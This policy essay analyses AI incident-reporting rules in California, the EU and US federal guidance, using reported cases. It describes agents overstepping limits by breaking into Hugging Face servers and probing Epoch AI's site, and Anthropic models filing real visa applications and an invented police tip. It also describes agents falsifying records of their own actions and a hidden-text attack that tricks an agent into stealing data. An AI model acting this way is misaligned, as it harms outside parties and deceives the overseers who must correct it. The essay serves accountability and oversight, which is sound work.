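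SB 53 follows much of this advice. It gives the state information that only companies had before, but it doesn't stop a company from training or releasing any model.

### How much evidence should a law require?

Between the veto and the new law, Casper and colleagues argued that a government that insists on strong evidence before it acts will systematically neglect some risks, because researchers and companies don't produce evidence about all risks equally. Harms that are easy to measure get more study, and companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial decisions behind it.

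Harms without precedent are the hardest to document. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Those nine successes couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 28%. If every launch has the same probability p of disaster, the probability of nine safe launches is (1 − p)⁹, which is still about 5% when p is 28%.

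But as Casper and colleagues mention, the successes had also led engineers to neglect safety warnings, so there was evidence of the danger before there was a disaster. The example supports taking warnings and near misses seriously at least as much as it supports acting without evidence.

They add that industries facing regulation have often called for more research to delay it, and they quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a reason to look hard at who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular request is wrong, since people also ask for evidence when a proposed rule would do harm.

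Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, among them Li and Arvind Narayanan. The article argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about risks. It also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing technology, which the trial with 153 novices tried to measure. Casper and colleagues find the article's proposed milestones too vague to use, and they object that it did not list five authors' ties to companies.

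The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because the standard in the 2024 article applies only to highly committal policy. Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they work. For food companies, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule on nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting, though their critics say they gave regulators no particular part in it. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of colleagues went further, recommending that governments require more disclosure from developers and monitor the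 harms of released systems. They also suggested work on rules that commit a government in advance to a certain response if certain evidence appears.

The remaining dispute is mostly about which rules commit a government heavily, and Casper and colleagues underestimate how much some of them do. They propose 15 process rules, including incident reporting, and call them all "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that a legislature could pass them without deciding which dangers are real. That may be true of a rule that makes developers register their models, but a rule that makes them report "substantial incidents" can't be risk-agnostic, because somebody has to decide what makes an incident substantial.

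### The theory inside California's definition

California's answer begins with catastrophe. As enacted, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
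- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" builds on this. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
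- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Its developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

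The three routes to catastrophe come from general claims about what advanced AI could do. Legislators had no cases to draw them from. Those claims now determine which cases the state will hear about. A chatbot that encourages many users to harm themselves, one at a time, doesn't meet the definition because no single incident has 50 victims. An algorithm that wrongly accuses thousands of families of fraud is outside the definition altogether.

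Even for the dangers the law covers, its reporting thresholds exclude most of the smaller events that might give warning. A developer would not have to report an agent that escaped its control and did $900 million of damage, as long as the agent hurt no one and did not deceive the developer. The developer also would not have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone was injured as a result.

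An absence of reports will therefore be hard to interpret. Suppose that one loss of control in 1,000 injures someone, and that developers report only the ones that do. By the rule of three (3 ÷ 0.001), a regulator who has received no reports can be 95% confident only that there were no more than about 3,000 losses of control.

SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. It would have given developers 72 hours to report any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. Newsom rejected the bill as insufficiently empirical, but it would probably have produced more evidence about near misses than the law he signed.

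### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, notes that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The attack clearly fell outside most of the definition. About 700 agents broke into another company's servers without permission, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

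The clause on deception is harder to apply. Some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions during a test of hacking ability. The test was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests that are may not apply. To decide whether the falsified records showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, an official has to choose between theories of why the agents falsified them. The records plausibly showed such a risk if the agents were scheming or practising skills that a schemer would need, but probably did not if the agents only wanted to fool an automated scorer. The outside investigators leaned towards the second theory, but they needed the agents' transcripts to reach that view. A state official who receives no report has no transcripts, and a company deciding whether to report has an obvious interest in the less alarming theory.

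This was among the most informative failures of an AI system on record. OpenAI chose to make it public and give outsiders access, but another company in the same position could lawfully have kept quiet. The law does need a threshold, because a state emergency office can't study every odd thing an agent does.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harms, and a single victim is enough. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The wrongly accused families would be much more likely to appear in European records than in Californian ones.

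In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will separately have to report them within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

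OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. According to GovAI, European rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The authorities may know that the attack happened but still depend on OpenAI's account of why.

Critics of the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents have also complained that it assumes each incident involves one system and has one cause. The attack fits that assumption badly because hundreds of agents divided up the work, and the causes included the agents' training, the impossible tasks, a badly isolated software store and alarms that managers misunderstood. If the form had only one box for the cause, the company would have to choose among these, and each choice would point to a different remedy.

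### GovAI's proposals and what they would cost

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the EU and the US states. The first two are to make near misses reportable and to cover what models do during training, testing and internal use. California's law already covers models in development, so the greater obstacle to reporting there is the severity of harm the law requires.

The main drawback of near-miss reporting is the volume of reports. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, a Tom's Hardware story, relays an Axios report from September that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. They included failed attempts, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. If a regulator received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, the work would take 40,000 hours, or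 about 22 full-time analysts. A government could afford that, but knowing which reports matter would be harder. Nuclear analysts had event trees to help with this, but nobody has comparable models for AI agents.

Near-miss reporting could also make careful companies look bad, because companies that watch their agents closely will find more to report. Regulators would need to know how many agents each company ran and how it monitored them before comparing their report totals.

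GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. A company can limit what a voluntary investigation covers. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the dates that outsiders could examine and, as METR recorded, excluded its own investigation process and planned remedies, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the company had investigated properly or whether its remedies would work. But an investigator with full access would see a developer's most valuable secrets, and few people without ties to the industry have the skills to do the job. An investigation would therefore need a much higher threshold than a report.

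On evidence, GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, and rules on which data developers must keep. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so better tracing would have saved days. Keeping more data could conflict with privacy law, however, because an agent's transcripts may contain personal information that companies must delete.

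The proposal with the most difficult trade-off is a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that companies need this protection because a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing at all, because a worried engineer's email can later persuade a jury.

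Yet Casper and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They want the law to make companies document risks and to let courts compare one company's documents with another's, since a company that has written down a danger will find it harder to justify ignoring it. A safe harbour weakens that pressure to act on known dangers. As a compromise, the law could bar courts from using the report itself against the company but still let them obtain the logs and emails behind it. Companies might still hesitate to write those emails, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot seems right.

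Finally, it recommends that developers plan repairs, that someone check on them, and that the lessons reach other companies. The warnings after Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, which suggests that sharing lessons is at least as important as reporting the incident.

### The visa applications and a federal definition

Three weeks after GovAI's brief, Anthropic disclosed several smaller events. Its models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, bypassed restrictions on public data and submitted forms they should not have, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The State Department said that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none because all were incomplete.

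Hoefer connects the applications with a test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted it. The connection is probably correct, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the agency in that test. The department reported the number of applications, and Anthropic provided the explanation.

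Anthropic wrote that the events had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House referred to the "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and a model could submit the wrong copy of a form without one.

Another case shows why it matters when the reporting period starts. On 18 July, during a test, a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted an invented sighting, which a spam filter caught before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

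| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| False tip to discovery | 72 days |
| Discovery to notification | 9 days |
| False tip to notification | 81 days |

Under a rule like California's, which gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident, nine days would have been on time, but the police complained about the whole delay, not just those nine days. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make a company look for incidents, and may reward one that doesn't look. Anthropic found most of these cases because it had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, first from cybersecurity tests and then from a much wider range. Another company that has disclosed nothing may have had fewer incidents or may not have searched.

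Within days, the federal Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had just created to oversee advanced AI, responded by declaring that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its statement called this "not optional" but specified no penalties, according to PJ Media. The force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

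On 16 October NIST and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

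This definition does not depend on the amount of harm. The attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies, and the visa applications probably do. The definition still reflects a theory that the most important thing to watch for is an agent departing from its instructions. It therefore excludes cases in which an outsider tricks an agent, for instance by hiding commands in a web page. That distinction makes sense for research on what agents are inclined to do, but it may not matter to the owner of a damaged server. A company also has to find out who or what prompted the agent before it can classify the event, which may take longer than a sensible deadline allows.

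NIST may fill part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is revising its general guidance on computer security incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm.

Under the practices, companies should keep better records than most past incidents have left, including model weights, logs that agents can't alter, and records of the actions their systems blocked. They should also check conclusions with humans and with models from a different family, which would have helped in the Hugging Face investigation, where an OpenAI model read most of the transcripts of OpenAI agents. But National Law Review, which is written for lawyers, also suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the results. If companies follow that advice,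 the reports may be more thorough, but fewer people may see them.

An executive at the security firm Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices are written for developers and neglect the organisations that agents break into. This is partly unfair, since the practices include developers notifying those organisations and sharing timelines and transcripts with them. They are much less helpful to an organisation that has to detect an agent without a developer's help. The executive counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, roughly half of which reached an outside party, and estimates that the true number is above 80. That total is his own tally, and his company sells security services.

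Harmless events can lead to useful changes. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for its riskiest tests. After the October cases, it extended this to all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, as HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports. Anthropic would not have had to report any of those cases under a rule that required an injury.

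### The voluntary reports of November

On 13 November two small organisations published accounts of the same events. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models for safety, had asked agents to find the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a test that the research organisation Epoch AI runs. The agents' instructions were never to stop or give up.

The agents searched Epoch's live website. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* describes about 40 agents sending more than 36,000 requests in three hours. Some posed as Epoch employees, and some tried to get into its database by typing commands where the site expected ordinary text. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and set up a channel for the agents to write to them. Trajectory then moved the test to a local copy of the site, but agents worked out the original's address and went back. Epoch AI's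 *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events in October and reports that the agents reached no private data. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended its tests on 2 November. Trajectory had identified the models as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but according to GeekWeek, Epoch had not independently verified which models were involved.

These events would be hard to classify under any of the definitions. Trajectory says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone, so their actions were uninstructed under the federal definition. But it had given them an impossible task and forbidden them to stop, and a lawyer could argue that this effectively instructed them. SB 53 requires the model's developer, here Google, to report incidents, but Trajectory was running the test and Epoch had the evidence.

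| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | A federal "control incident"? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Yes |
| Visa applications | Almost certainly not | Probably |
| False tip to police | Almost certainly not | Arguable, since the model may have been producing an example |
| Attempts on Epoch AI's website | Almost certainly not | Probably, despite the instruction never to give up |
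| Hidden text tricks an agent into stealing data | Only if the harm is catastrophic or someone is injured | No, because an outsider instructed the agent |

Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, sees the two reports as the start of a familiar process. Insurers paid for Lloyd's Register to inspect ships, and for Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, long before governments wrote comparable rules. Trajectory openly reported its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that organisations testing AI should, at a minimum, get consent from anyone the test might affect, monitor the test while it runs, and publish a full report afterwards.

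Neely concedes that two reports are a small sample and that both organisations wanted to look open. He thinks each was kept candid mainly by knowing that the other would publish. That is plausible in this case, but it requires a victim that notices the intrusion, can trace it and is willing to write about it. Epoch studies AI and noticed the agents while they were still active, whereas the Philadelphia police learned of their false tip only because Anthropic told them.
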